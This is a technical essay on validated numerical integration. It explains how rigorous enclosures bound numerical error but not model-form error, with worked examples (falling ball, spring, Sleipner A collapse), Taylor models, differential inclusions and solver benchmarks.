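# Rigorous enclosures and physical reality: numerical error versus model-form error in simulation

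## Two kinds of error in a simulation

A physics simulation is a computer program that predicts how a physical system will change over time by solving equations that describe it. Its prediction can be wrong because the program solves the equations inaccurately or because the equations describe the system inaccurately. Validated integration addresses the first kind of error. An ordinary program returns a single approximate solution to a differential equation, but validated integration returns an enclosure, which is a set that provably contains the exact solution. It does not address the second kind of error, and people who build and rely on simulations disagree about how to handle that.

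### Models, simulators and their errors

A physical model, in the sense used here, is a differential equation:

dx/dt = f(x, p, u)

The state x is the list of numbers that specifies the system's condition at one instant, such as positions and velocities. The parameters p are constants like mass or a friction coefficient, and the inputs u are outside influences, such as a motor's torque or a gust of wind. The function f gives the rate at which the state changes. Given the starting state, the parameters and the inputs, the equation normally determines all later motion. That motion is the exact solution, which exists even if no one can write a formula for it.

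A simulator is a program that approximates the exact solution in time steps. The simplest method, Euler's, treats the current rate of change as constant over a short interval h, so the new x is the old x plus h times f(x, p, u). The rate actually changes during the interval, so each step introduces a small error, and rounding to a finite number of digits adds a little more.

Numerical error is the difference between the computed result and the exact solution of the model's equations, caused by finite time steps and rounding. Parameter error comes from wrong values of constants in equations whose form is right. Model-form error is the difference that remains between reality and the exact solution even with the best parameter values, because the equations omit or idealize something.

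Write y for what the real system does, y_M for the exact solution of the model and ŷ for the number the simulator prints. The triangle inequality then gives

|y − ŷ| ≤ |y − y_M| + |y_M − ŷ|

The total error is at most the distance from the real value y to the model's exact solution y_M plus the distance from y_M to the computed result ŷ. The first distance includes parameter error and model-form error, and the second is numerical error. An enclosure is guaranteed to contain y_M, so if it also contains ŷ, the numerical error cannot exceed the enclosure's width. The enclosure is computed without using y, so it does not limit the first distance.

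The same triangle inequality also implies that the total error is at least |y − y_M| − |y_M − ŷ|. As the numerical error |y_M − ŷ| approaches zero, the total error approaches the model-form error |y − y_M|.

### A ball dropped from 100 metres

Suppose someone drops a ball from 100 m and wants to know its speed at impact. The textbook model leaves out air resistance, so the speed v grows at the constant rate g = 9.81 m/s². The exact solution for a fall from height H is v = √(2gH). Here that gives √1962, or about 44.3 m/s, reached after 4.52 seconds. A rigorous solver could return the interval from 44.2944 to 44.2945 m/s, and could make it arbitrarily narrow by using smaller steps and more digits.

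Now put the air back. For a drag force that grows with the square of the speed, the equation becomes

dv/dt = g(1 − v²/v_T²)

where v_T is the terminal speed, at which drag balances weight and the ball stops accelerating. Solving for speed as a function of height fallen gives v² = v_T²(1 − e^(−2gH/v_T²)). A light ball with a terminal speed of 30 m/s lands at 28.3 m/s, after 5.36 seconds.

If we assume the second equation is true, the rigorous solver's interval is still guaranteed to contain the solution of the first equation, but the ball's real speed, 28.3 m/s, lies outside it by about 160,000 times the interval's width. A wider interval might have contained the real speed, but only by accident, because the computation did not include air resistance.

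A smaller time step does not help. Euler's method, applied to the drag-free equation, gives these impact speeds:

| Time step | Computed speed | Distance from the drag-free exact solution | Distance from the real ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 44.79 m/s | 0.49 m/s | 16.53 m/s |
| 0.01 s | 44.34 m/s | 0.05 m/s | 16.09 m/s |
| 0.001 s | 44.30 m/s | 0.005 m/s | 16.05 m/s |
| limit of ever smaller steps | 44.29 m/s | 0 | 16.04 m/s |

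Each tenfold cut in the step reduces the numerical error tenfold, as theory predicts for this method, while the last column barely changes. Refinement can even make the result slightly worse. A common variant of Euler's method updates the speed first and then moves the ball at the new speed. With a step of 0.1 s it gives 43.80 m/s, and refining the step raises the answer to 44.29 m/s, further from the real ball's speed. The coarse run was closer because its numerical error partly cancelled the model-form error.

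No single value of g makes the drag-free model match both the measured impact speed and the measured fall time. An ordinary parameter error, such as using 9.80 for g instead of 9.81, changes the impact speed by only about 0.02 m/s. Setting g to 3.99 would match the measured speed of 28.3 m/s, but the model would then predict a fall of 7.08 seconds, when the real fall takes 5.36. The error that remains with the best compromise value of g is model-form error. The drag equation also has some model-form error, since it ignores wind and spin.

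*Methodology for Computational Fluid Dynamics Code Verification/Validation* (Oberkampf, Blottner and Aeschliman, 1995) discusses the flow across a long circular cylinder, which depends on the Reynolds number, a measure of how strongly inertia outweighs viscosity. Below 49 the flow is steady and two-dimensional. From 49 to 180 it is unsteady but still two-dimensional, and above 180 it appears always to be three-dimensional. Mittal and Balachandar simulated the flow at 525 in both two and three dimensions, and both simulations settled into a regular repeating solution. The mean drag coefficient was 1.44 in two dimensions and 1.24 in three, and experiments give a value very close to 1.24. Leaving out one dimension therefore raised the computed drag by about 16 per cent, yet the two-dimensional run showed no sign of a problem. Oberkampf and colleagues remark that its results were reasonable,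 but "they have little relationship to nature". The same simplification would have done no harm at a Reynolds number of 100, where the flow is two-dimensional.

In large programs the two kinds of error are easy to confuse. Oberkampf and Blottner (1997), in *Issues in Computational Fluid Dynamics Code Verification and Validation*, sort the errors of a simulation into physical modelling, discretization and solution, programming mistakes, and round-off. Discretization replaces continuous equations with ones a computer can handle, as Euler's method does by dividing time into steps. They treat modelling errors as completely separate from numerical ones, and complain that most developers of large codes seldom keep the two apart. For example, a developer will try a new boundary condition in the code without asking what it means for the continuous equations.

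Oberkampf and Blottner's comparison with electronics shows which problems remain once the numerics are good. Solvers for the ordinary differential equations of circuits became so dependable that designers gave up most of their bench experiments. They report that the open issues in circuit simulation then became how real components behave as voltage, current and temperature vary, which are questions about parameters and model form.

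### Verification, validation and formal verification

A simulation needs two checks, which engineers call numerical verification and validation. Verification tests whether the program solves its equations correctly. Validation tests by experiment whether the equations describe the physical system well enough for a stated use.

Roache (1998), in *Verification of Codes and Calculations*, takes both slogans from the software engineer Barry Boehm and from Frederick Blottner, a fluid dynamicist at Sandia National Laboratories. Blottner's paper with Oberkampf uses the same words and cites, among other works, page 37 of Boehm's 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics*. Boehm's questions applied to any kind of software. Baylor University's *The Difference Between Verification and Validation in Software Testing* attributes to him the questions "Am I building the product right?" and "Am I building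 the right product?" The fluid dynamicists' version refers to equations instead of a product.

The National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012) divides numerical verification into code verification and solution verification. Code verification checks whether the program correctly implements its algorithms. Roache recommends a powerful test in which the tester picks a function and substitutes it into the equations to find the extra source term that would make it an exact solution. The tester then runs the program with that term added and checks that the error shrinks at the expected rate as the grid gets finer.

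Solution verification estimates the numerical error in a particular run, usually by repeating the run at a finer resolution. If the error shrinks in proportion to a known power of the step, two runs are enough to estimate the value to which the results converge, a method called Richardson extrapolation. Applied to the first two rows of the table above, it gives 44.294 m/s, which matches the drag-free answer to three decimals, but it does not detect the gap between that answer and 28.3 m/s. Blottner, in *Accurate Navier-Stokes results for the hypersonic flow over a spherical Nosetip*, used the same extrapolation to judge the errors of his solutions on three grids.

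These are estimates, so Roache multiplies them by a safety factor, 3 for a study with two grids and 1.25 for a careful one with three or more. He still describes the result as an error band only "in a loose statistical sense". An enclosure bounds the same error with a proof, which makes it the strongest form of solution verification. Such proofs are not always available. In 2012 the National Research Council found that methods existed for tight two-sided error bounds on linear elliptic equations, a class that includes steady heat flow, but that comparable methods were lacking for problems with nonlinearities or several interacting physical phenomena. Validated integration deals mainly with ordinary differential equations like the ball's, in which time is the only independent variable.

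A "validated" integrator belongs entirely to numerical verification and performs no validation in the engineers' sense. Someone who reads "validated" on a data sheet could easily take it for a claim about experiments.

Validation requires measurements, and its result applies to a particular use of a code. Roache argues that nobody can validate a code as such, only a calculation or a range of calculations made with it. His example is a program for incompressible flow, in which the fluid's density stays constant. If a user applies it to a re-entry vehicle at twenty times the speed of sound, the results will disagree with experiment because the model is wrong for that flow, though the program may still be solving its equations flawlessly. Simple assumptions can also cause disagreement. NAFEMS's *What is Verification and Validation?* gives the case of a beam clamped rigidly at one end, which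 is easy to describe mathematically, but no laboratory can build a perfectly rigid clamp. The same leaflet assigns verification to mathematics and validation to physics, and stresses that only physical observation can settle whether a model is adequate.

Formal verification, a third activity, shares the word "verification" with the first but means mathematical proof that a system, as modelled, satisfies a stated property. Computer scientists developed it for programs, where the proof compares the code with a formal specification of what the code should do. Collofello's *Introduction to Software Verification and Validation* (1988) repeats the software researcher William Howden's caution that there is no absolute proof of correctness, only proof that one description of a product is equivalent to another. A proof can still succeed when the specification fails to capture what the user wanted.

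A model is one description of a physical system, and a property proved for the model can be false of the system. For example, in a model without drag, a ball dropped from 100 m lands within 4.6 seconds, with 0.08 seconds to spare, and an enclosure of the landing time below 4.6 seconds would prove this. With drag, the ball takes 5.36 seconds, although every step of the proof is correct. Someone still leaving the landing spot at 4.6 seconds would have time to get clear, but someone counting on catching the ball by then would still be waiting.

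### Three responses

An optimizer is any procedure, including reinforcement learning, that searches for the design or control policy that scores best in a model. Errors in the model matter more when an optimizer is used, because it compares many candidates and may select one that scores well only because the model is inaccurate for it.

There are three broad views on how to handle the error that an enclosure does not account for. Some researchers would make the numerics rigorous first, so that any remaining disagreement with reality must come from the model or its constants. Others would include model error in the computed set, by letting parameters range over intervals or adding bounded unknown disturbances, until the set is wide enough to contain the real system's behavior. Many engineers would spend the effort on experiments, because they think only measurements provide information about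 what the equations left out.

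## The case for rigorous numerics: what an enclosure proves

When a simulation disagrees with an experiment, rigorous numerics rules out the time step and rounding, leaving the model, its parameters and the measurement as possible causes. The mathematician Ramon Moore began this work in the 1960s, and Rudolf Lohner, Nedialko Nedialkov, Martin Berz and Kyoko Makino extended it to harder problems.

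The same computation can also rule out a wrong constant as the cause of a mismatch with measurement. For the ball dropped from 100 m, allowing g any value from 9.70 to 9.90 m/s², a wider range than occurs on the Earth's surface, gives drag-free impact speeds from 44.04 to 44.50 m/s. The real ball lands much more slowly, so if the height and the speed measurement are sound, the equation is wrong.

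Without such a bound, numerical error can be mistaken for a property of the physical system. A mass on a frictionless spring, with the equation x″ = −x, oscillates at constant amplitude. Euler's method with a step of 0.1 multiplies its energy by 1.01 at every step, which adds about 87 per cent per cycle. An engineer who tunes a damping constant until the simulated amplitude also stays constant will settle on 0.1, although the true value is zero. With that damping, the exact solution loses 27 per cent of its amplitude each cycle, so the fitted constant will give wrong predictions in any more accurate program.

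### One validated step

*On Taylor model based integration of ODEs* (Neher, Jackson and Nedialkov, 2005) describes the two stages of Moore's method in detail. The solver first finds a rough box that contains the solution throughout the step, then uses that box to compute a much tighter enclosure at the step's end. Both stages use interval arithmetic, which adds and multiplies ranges of numbers. The computer rounds every lower end down and every upper end up, so rounding can widen a range but cannot exclude the true value.

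To find the rough box for a step of length h from a starting value x₀, the solver guesses a box R and checks whether

x₀ + [0, h] · f(R) ⊆ R

Here f(R) is a range that contains every rate of change the equation allows inside R. For x′ = −x with x(0) = 1 and h = 0.1, the guess R = [0.9, 1.0] gives rates between −1.0 and −0.9. Multiplying them by [0, 0.1] gives [−0.1, 0], and adding the initial value 1 gives [0.9, 1.0], which fits inside R. The guess [0.95, 1.0] fails because the formula again gives [0.9, 1.0], which extends below 0.95.

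The proof behind this test uses the Picard operator, which turns any curve y(t) into a new curve x₀ + ∫f(y(s))ds. A curve solves the differential equation from x₀ exactly when the operator leaves it unchanged. If y stays inside R, then f(y) stays inside f(R), so the new curve stays inside x₀ + [0, h] · f(R) and therefore, by the test, inside R. A fixed-point theorem then shows that the operator leaves some curve in R unchanged. Alexandre dit Sandretto and Chapoutot explain in *Validated Explicit and Implicit Runge-Kutta Methods* (2016) that the test proves that a solution exists, is unique and lies in R.

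For the second stage, Taylor's theorem gives

x(h) = x₀ + h x′(0) + (h²/2) x″(0) + (h³/6) x‴(ξ)

where ξ is some unknown time during the step. In the example the first three terms add up to 1 − 0.1 + 0.005 = 0.905. The third derivative is −x, and the rough box guarantees that x(ξ) lies between 0.9 and 1.0, so the last term lies between −0.000167 and −0.000150. The solver therefore returns [0.904833, 0.904850]. The exact value, e^(−0.1), is 0.904837 to six decimals.

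Stopping one term earlier would give [0.9045, 0.9050], which is 30 times wider. Practical solvers use many more terms. Bingwei Zhang and Chee Yap's *Covers for Initial Value Problem* (2026) takes the series to order 20. However, extra terms do not help the first stage. For x′ = −x, no box passes the test once the step exceeds 1. Neher and colleagues note that this simple test usually restricts the whole method to steps about as short as Euler's, whatever the order of the series.

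### Why enclosures grow, and what Taylor models do about it

Difficulties begin at the next step, which starts from an interval. Solutions of x′ = −x draw together over time, so an interval X of starting values should shrink to 0.905 times its width in each step. But if the solver evaluates X − 0.1X + 0.005X term by term, interval arithmetic treats the three X's as unrelated quantities, and the width grows by a factor of 1.105 per step, or more than 20,000-fold over 100 steps. Rewriting the expression as 0.905X fixes this, but complicated nonlinear equations can rarely be simplified this way.

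Moore discovered another source of growth, the wrapping effect, in the equations of the frictionless spring. In a plot of position against velocity, a square of possible starting states rotates without changing size. After an eighth of a turn the square stands on its corner, and the smallest upright box around it has sides √2 times as long. The solver must carry that whole box into the next step, including corners that no true solution reaches. After eight such steps the true square is back where it started, but the box has sides 16 times as long. Shorter steps increase the growth per turn, which approaches a factor of e^(2π), or about 535, as the step shrinks.

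Lohner reduced this growth by letting the box rotate with the solutions, and his program AWA became the standard for validated integration. But nonlinear equations can bend a set of states into a crescent, and any convex shape that encloses it, including a rotated box, must also include the crescent's hollow.

Berz and Makino replaced the box with a Taylor model, which is a polynomial in the starting values plus a small remainder interval. Neher and colleagues work through the system u′ = v, v′ = u², with u starting within 0.05 of 1 and v within 0.05 of −1. They write the starting values as 1 + a and −1 + b, where a and b each range over [−0.05, 0.05]. A third-order step of 0.1 gives

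u = 0.904667 + 1.01a + 0.1b + [−0.000051, 0.000079]

v = −0.909333 + 0.19a + 1.01b + 0.1a² + [−0.000176, 0.000161]

The polynomial part of u varies by 0.111 over the starting set, and its remainder is about a thousandth as wide. Because a and b appear in both formulas, the Taylor model also records which values of u go with which values of v, which an upright box does not. The polynomial can follow a curved set, and wrapping affects only the remainders.

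Those remainders still accumulate, and in the simplest version of the method they often grow exponentially until the integration breaks down. Berz and Makino added ways to absorb the remainder into the polynomial and keep the polynomial well scaled. In *Rigorous lower bounds for the domains of definition of extended generating functions*, Erdélyi, Hoefkens and Berz (2025) used Taylor models to enclose the motion of particles through a cell of accelerator magnets, and reported that the approach avoids wrapping "to very high order". Other researchers have applied Taylor models to motion in the solar system.

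### What the guarantee assumes

Suppose a validated solver receives an equation dx/dt = f(x, p), a starting set X₀, a parameter box P and a time T, and returns a set X_T. This result proves that for every starting state in X₀ and every p in P, the equation has exactly one solution up to time T, and its value at time T lies in X_T.

Each part of that statement is a premise. The enclosure applies to the equation as programmed, so if the drag term has the wrong sign, the solver will rigorously enclose the motion of a ball that air speeds up. The real starting state must lie in X₀ and the real constants in P. The solver usually treats each parameter as an extra state variable whose rate of change is zero, so the enclosure covers every constant value in the range but not a value that drifts during the motion. Gusts and other time-varying inputs need a different kind of model.

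For the solution to be unique, the function f must also be Lipschitz, meaning that the rates at two states differ by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between the states. The Taylor step requires further derivatives of f, up to the order of the remainder.

Finally, the software has to control its own rounding errors, and some tools that compute reachable sets do not. Collins, Geretti and colleagues (2025), in *Rigorous Function Calculi in Ariadne*, point out that the widely used tool CORA has Taylor models but computes with them in approximate floating-point arithmetic. The sets CORA computes may be accurate, but they are not proofs in the sense used here.

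### Impacts and the exploits that disappear

Rigid impacts violate the smoothness assumption. When a hard ball hits a floor in such a model, its velocity jumps instantly, so the jump has no finite rate of change. Tools such as Ariadne, which Collins, Geretti and colleagues develop, handle this with a hybrid system, in which periods of smooth motion alternate with sudden events that occur when the state meets a given condition. The solver encloses the smooth motion, finds a range of times in which the event must occur, applies the model's rule for the event to every state in that range, and continues.

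For example, suppose someone drops a ball from a height between 0.99 and 1.01 m, and in the model it rebounds from the floor at 80 per cent of its impact speed. Without drag, the ball hits the floor between 0.449 and 0.454 seconds after release. Its speed is between 4.40 and 4.46 m/s just before impact and between 3.52 and 3.57 m/s just after. Between the earliest and latest impact times, the enclosure must include both falling and rising balls.

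Glancing contact is harder because if some starting states in the set clip the edge of a table and others just miss it, their later paths separate abruptly. Collins, Geretti and colleagues cite a basic theorem that no computer can evaluate a discontinuous operation to arbitrary accuracy in every case. A rigorous solver can remain correct by keeping both outcomes, but the set may become too wide to be useful. With dry friction, the equations may not even have a unique solution.

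Rigorous treatment of events removes some well-known faults that a policy or design could exploit in a simulator. One is tunnelling, in which an object passes through a wall without a detected collision. A ball moving at 50 m/s covers half a metre in a step of 0.01 seconds, so a program that checks for contact only at the end of each step can miss a wall 10 cm thick. The rough box from the first stage of a validated step contains every position during the step, including those inside the wall, so the solver cannot skip the collision. Another fault is free energy. Euler's method alone added 1 per cent to the simulated spring's energy at each step, and an optimizer rewarded for height or speed could exploit that gain. Energy is constant in the exact solution, so a narrow enclosure excludes the gain.

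A rigorous enclosure does not remove faults in the equations being solved. For example, many simulators represent a wall as a stiff spring that pushes back harder the deeper an object sinks into it. If the spring has a stiffness of 100,000 N/m and acts over 10 cm, it can absorb 500 joules, but a 1 kg ball moving at 50 m/s has 1,250 joules of kinetic energy. The ball therefore passes through the wall in the model's exact solution, and a validated solver would prove that it does.

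### The loss of Sleipner A

Numerical error has also contributed to the loss of a structure. On 23 August 1991, Norwegian Contractors was lowering the concrete base of the Sleipner A gas platform into a fjord near Stavanger to prepare it for its deck when a wall failed and water rushed in. Wackers (2004), in *Resonating Cultures*, reports that all 22 people on board escaped before the structure sank 18 minutes later. Collins, Vecchio and colleagues (2000), in *Failure of an Offshore Platform*, put the total loss at about $700 million.

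The error came from a spatial mesh. The designers had used finite-element analysis, which divides a structure into small blocks, called elements, and solves the equations of elasticity approximately on them. The wall that failed belonged to a tricell, a triangular gap between neighbouring round cells that was open to the sea at the top, so its walls had to withstand the water pressure. Wackers traces how the mesh there became too coarse. The engineers had thinned the walls to save weight, which left the tricell walls too long for their thickness. They shortened these walls by filling in the corners, which reduced the number of elements across each wall from six to four. They also kept some skewed elements, whose angles were within the limits in their software handbook.

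As a result, the analysis underestimated the shear force, which tends to slice through the wall. Wackers puts the shortfall at 43 per cent, NAFEMS's *The Sleipner Incident* (2016) puts it at 45, and a web page that excerpts the accident report by SINTEF, the Norwegian research institute that advised the investigation, gives 47. This was numerical error, because the correct shear force follows from the same elastic model. NAFEMS calculates it by hand, using the fact that, by symmetry, each end of the wall must carry half the load on the wall. When NAFEMS repeated the analysis on a coarse mesh and calculated the shear force from the computed stresses, the result even had the wrong sign on one side of the critical section.

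A rigorous two-sided bound would have exposed the problem. By 2012, the National Research Council had found that tight bounds were available for elliptic equations, which include those of linear elasticity. With four elements the bound would probably have been wide, but it would have contained the true shear, and the designers would have had to refine the mesh or reinforce the wall for the worst case.

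Rigorous numerics might still not have saved the platform. Collins, Vecchio and colleagues found that the design-code formula for the wall's strength was also badly wrong. It predicted failure under 120 m of water, but the wall gave way at about 65 m. The wall needed to withstand 70 m, or 105 m with the intended safety factor of 1.5. If the 120 m figure assumes the correct shear force, the wall would have met the formula's requirement even with perfect numerics. Such an overestimate of strength is an error in the model. The engineers who designed the replacement used slide-rule-era hand calculations instead of waiting for better software, and the new base received its deck in April 1993.

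### Reach and cost in 2025 and 2026

Validated integration is still much more expensive than ordinary simulation. Zhang and Yap (2026), in *Taylor Tube Method for Validated IVP*, compute a collection of boxes that covers every possible end state and exceeds the true set by no more than a tolerance the user chooses. These are some of their results with the fastest version of the method:

| System | Variables | Starting range | Time span | Tolerance | Boxes | Run time |
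|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volterra (predators and prey) | 2 | ±0.1 | 2 | 0.01 | 1,024 | 7.1 s |
| Van der Pol (electrical oscillator) | 2 | ±0.1 | 2 | 0.01 | 4,098 | 34.1 s |
| Lorenz (chaotic convection) | 3 | ±0.001 | 1 | 1.0 | 8 | 0.27 s |
| Rössler (chaotic test system) | 3 | ±0.1 | 2 | 1.0 | 8 | 0.11 s |

The chaotic systems seem to need little computation partly because their tolerance is a hundred times looser, and the Lorenz run also starts from a much smaller box. Chaos magnifies small differences exponentially, so a tight answer over a long time requires extremely precise starting values. Van der Hoeven (2025) notes in *Certifying trajectories of dynamical systems* that the working precision has to grow with this magnification. If a motion magnifies differences a million-fold, the computer needs about 20 extra binary digits to get any useful result.

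Reliability has improved more than speed. Most validated solvers are only partially correct, meaning that any answer they return is right but they may never return one. *A Novel Approach to the Initial Value Problem* (Zhang and Yap, 2025) gives the first algorithm for such general equations that is proven to always finish, provided that the solutions exist over the whole time span. Nobody knows how to check that condition in general. Users of their program also don't have to choose the step size and order, which AWA left to experts. Van der Hoeven's approach first computes a whole trajectory by ordinary means, then certifies it. The pieces can then run in parallel, and the loss of precision grows with the logarithm of the number of steps instead of in proportion to it.

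The number of variables is a harder limit. A walking robot with 12 joints has 18 ways to move, counting the position and orientation of its body, and therefore 36 state variables. If a method covers the starting set with smaller boxes, halving every side of a box produces 8 pieces with three variables and about 69 billion with 36. Taylor models can often handle a large starting set without splitting it, but Alexandre dit Sandretto and Chapoutot describe them as computationally demanding too, since their polynomials gain terms quickly as variables are added.

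## The case for putting model error inside the enclosure: parameter ranges and differential inclusions

An enclosure covers only the equations given to the solver, but a solver can work on a family of equations at once. Many control engineers therefore represent their uncertainty about the physics as a set in the model, and compute every motion that the set allows. If the real system follows some member of the family, the result contains its motion, even if nobody knows which member.

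### Fixed constants and changing disturbances

Engineers describe such a family in two main ways. A parameter box gives a range for each unknown constant:

x′ = f(x, p), with p fixed somewhere in P

A differential inclusion gives a set of allowed rates of change at each state:

x′ ∈ f(x) + W

The symbol ∈ means "is a member of". W, the disturbance set, is a bounded set of unknown inputs. The rate equals f(x) plus some member of W, and that member may change from one instant to the next.

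A parameter box requires the equations to have the right form and their constants to stay fixed during the motion, whereas the inclusion requires only that the error in the model's rate of change always stay within the bounds set by W.

For the ball dropped from 100 m, no single value of g lets the drag-free model match both the impact speed and the fall time. A parameter range for g, however wide, therefore contains no value that reproduces the real fall.

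The inclusion v′ ∈ 9.81 + [−8.81, 0] does contain the real fall, because drag slows the ball by at most 8.7 m/s² and so stays within the allowed range. The resulting range of impact speeds is wide, from 14.1 to 44.3 m/s, but knowing more about the drag can narrow it. If drag grows with the square of the speed, and the terminal speed stays between 25 and 35 m/s but may vary during the fall, the impact speed must lie between 24.5 and 31.3 m/s.

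Huang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Reachability Analysis for Linear Systems with Uncertain Parameters using Polynomial Zonotopes*, illustrate the distinction between constant and time-varying parameters with a simplified car that can turn at up to π/2 radians per second in either direction. At 1 m/s, a car that turns hard left for one second and hard right for the next ends up facing its original direction, 1.27 m to the left of its original line. If the turning rate must stay constant for both seconds, the car can end up facing that way only by driving straight, so a box of constant parameters misses the swerve. Most of the methods the paper reviews for linear systems with uncertain parameters assume that the parameters are constant.

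That assumption is reasonable for quantities that are constant but nobody has measured exactly. *Efficient reachability analysis of parametric linear hybrid systems with time-triggered transitions* (2020) varies seven physical constants in a model of an electrically driven caliper by about 1 per cent. *Reachability Analysis for Robustness Evaluation of the Sit-To-Stand Movement* (2018) uses an interval of constant parameters to test a powered leg brace that helps its wearer stand up.

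### Why constant disturbances are not enough

A solver that accepts parameter ranges can miss reachable states of a differential inclusion if the user represents the disturbance by adding a constant term to the equation and entering W as its range. This shortcut would work only if every state that a varying disturbance can reach could also be reached by some constant disturbance. Kapela and Zgliczynski (2007), in *A Lohner-type algorithm for control systems and ordinary differential inclusions*, warn against the shortcut and give a counterexample that they credit to S. Sedziwy.

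The example is the frictionless spring again, now with a small unknown force. Kapela and Zgliczynski disturb both of its equations, but disturbing the force is enough:

x′ = y, y′ = −x + w(t), with |w(t)| ≤ e

Let the mass start at rest at the origin. If w always equals e, the solution is x = e(1 − cos t), which swings between 0 and 2e forever. An enclosure of every constant disturbance therefore keeps |x| within 2e at all times. Now let w = e sin t. This force never exceeds e either, but it pushes in time with the motion, and the solution is

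x = (e/2)(sin t − t cos t)

Differentiating twice gives x″ = (e/2)(sin t + t cos t), and adding x gives e sin t, as the equation requires. The factor t makes the swings grow without limit. At t = 100, after about 16 cycles, the mass is about 43e from its starting point. If e is 0.01 and distances are in metres, a proof based on constant disturbances would give a bound of 2 cm on that distance, while the sine disturbance, which is also allowed, moves the mass 43 cm. A force that switches between +e and −e every half cycle is worse still and can push the mass out to about 64e in the same time.

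To handle varying disturbances, Kapela and Zgliczynski's algorithm starts each time step by finding a rough box that contains the solution under every allowed disturbance. It then takes an ordinary validated step with the disturbance fixed at one value. Finally, it adds an interval wide enough to cover the effect of any other disturbance history.

They tested it on this oscillator over one full cycle, with a force disturbance of up to 0.1 and a starting state within 0.01 of x = 1, y = 0. The effect of any constant force cancels over a full cycle, so a parameter box would return the starting set, which is 0.02 wide. The true reachable set, which contains every state that an allowed disturbance can produce, is 0.82 wide. Their algorithm gave a width of 0.848 with 100 steps and 0.82003 with 100,000. A solver that returned only the starting set would therefore be wrong, because it would omit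 states that the oscillator can reach.

### How a small error in the rate grows

The interval that the algorithm adds comes from a standard bound. Let r be the distance between a disturbed solution and an undisturbed one that start together. The disturbance changes the rate by at most e, and the gap between the two states changes it by at most Lr, where L is the Lipschitz constant. So r′ ≤ Lr + e. Multiplying by exp(−Lt) and rearranging gives

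d/dt [r exp(−Lt)] ≤ e exp(−Lt)

Integrating from time 0, when r is 0, and multiplying by exp(Lt) gives

r(t) ≤ e(exp(Lt) − 1)/L

When L is 0 the bound becomes et.

Kapela and Zgliczynski replace the Lipschitz constant with the logarithmic norm, which Germund Dahlquist and S. M. Lozinskii introduced independently in 1958. The logarithmic norm measures how fast two nearby solutions can separate, and it is negative when they must move closer together. A Lipschitz constant is never negative, because it depends only on how much the solutions' rates of change differ, not on whether that difference brings them closer.

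Whether the enclosure stays useful depends on the sign of L. In the next table, the model's velocity error is at most 0.01 m/s, and an obstacle is 1 m from the computed path.

| L (per second) | Bound after 1 s | After 5 s | After 10 s | Bound reaches the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.006 m | 0.010 m | 0.010 m | never |
| 0 | 0.010 m | 0.050 m | 0.100 m | after 100 s |
| 1 | 0.017 m | 1.47 m | 220 m | after 4.6 s |

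With L = 1, the enclosure reaches the obstacle after 4.6 seconds, after which the solver cannot prove that the system misses it. A model ten times as accurate would delay this by only 2.3 seconds. A better algorithm does not always help, because for the equation x′ = x + w a constant disturbance of 0.01 reaches the bound exactly. A feedback controller may help by pulling the system back toward its planned path strongly enough to make L negative.

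Chaotic systems have the same difficulty. In Kapela and Zgliczynski's test on the Rössler equations, the disturbance in each rate of change was at most 0.0001 and the starting set was 0.0002 wide. When the motion next crossed the starting plane, one variable's range had grown to 0.32, about 1,600 times its starting width.

L also depends on how the user measures distance. For the oscillator, straight-line distance gives a logarithmic norm of 0 and a bound of 100e at t = 100, reasonably close to the true 64e. If distance means the larger of the two coordinates, L is 1 and the bound is about 10⁴³e. Solvers limit this overestimate by applying the bound to one short step at a time. *Efficient Norm-Based Reachable Sets via Iterative Dynamic Programming* (2025) presents a method that also optimizes how the enclosing set changes as it moves.

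### Replacing an unknown input with a simple one

Adding a separate error interval at every step is crude, because the solver then forgets which disturbance caused which error. Gonzalez, Geretti and colleagues (2023), in *A higher order method for input-affine uncertain systems*, developed a more accurate method for the tool Ariadne. It applies to equations of the form

x′ = f(x) + g₁(x)v₁(t) + … + g_m(x)v_m(t)

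Each unknown input vᵢ can vary in any way between −Vᵢ and Vᵢ, and the functions gᵢ describe how its effect depends on the state. Even in a single time step, such an input has infinitely many possible histories, and no computer can list them. The method therefore does the following in each step:

1. It replaces each unknown input with a simple function that has at most two adjustable numbers, such as a constant or a straight line.
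2. It bounds the rates of change, and their derivatives, over a box that contains all solutions.
3. From those bounds it calculates how far the end state under any real input can lie from the end state under the best-matching simple one.
4. It integrates the simplified equation with Taylor models and treats the adjustable numbers as extra variables, so one calculation covers all their values.
5. It widens the result by the distance from the third stage.
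6. When the result contains too many adjustable numbers, it merges the least important ones into the error interval.

The second adjustable number lets the substitute force match whether the push came early or late, as well as its average. For example, an unknown force accelerates a resting 1 kg mass at 1 m/s² for 0.05 seconds and then at −1 m/s² for another 0.05 seconds. The mass ends at rest, 2.5 mm from where it began. The average force is zero, so a constant substitute predicts no movement. A sloping line can match both the average and the timing, and it gives the right end position. To do this, the line may have to exceed the real limit on the force by up to two thirds, so the method allows for that.

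When a constant replaces the unknown input over each time step, halving the step cuts the error of one step about fourfold. A substitute with two adjustable numbers cuts it about eightfold if there is only one unknown input, or if the effects of the inputs do not depend on the state. A counterexample by Gonzalez and colleagues shows that this improvement can fail when several inputs interact with the state. For linear systems, *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) uses a related method that holds the input constant in each step and adds a set enclosing the difference from a varying input.

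The Higgins-Sel'kov system, a biochemical oscillator, has two variables and three unknown inputs. Each step adds two adjustable numbers per input, plus one per variable to absorb the error interval. That makes 8 per step and 4,000 over the 500 steps of the test. *Higher Order Method for Differential Inclusions* (Živanović Gonzalez, Collins and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the work, reports that without merging, the two-number versions did not finish this system in eight hours and the constant version took about three hours. With merging every 12 steps, the straight-line version took 38 seconds, and its enclosure was a third narrower than the one from the three-hour run.

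Gonzalez and colleagues compared Ariadne with two other tools, Flow* and CORA, on ten systems. The table converts their scores into the geometric mean of the final box's side lengths, so smaller is better. CORA's results are for reference only, since they are not rigorous.

| System | Ariadne | Flow* | CORA | Ariadne, 4× disturbance | Flow*, 4× disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higgins-Sel'kov | 0.020 | 0.026 | 0.123 | 0.087 | failed |
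| Chemical reactor | 0.0020 | 0.0059 | 0.0011 | 0.016 | failed |
| Lotka-Volterra | 0.069 | failed | 0.595 | 0.858 | failed |
| Jet engine | 0.065 | 0.072 | 0.085 | 0.202 | 0.207 |
| PI controller | 0.182 | 0.196 | 0.183 | 0.601 | 0.634 |
| Jerk equation 21 | 0.043 | 0.083 | 0.175 | 0.114 | 0.179 |
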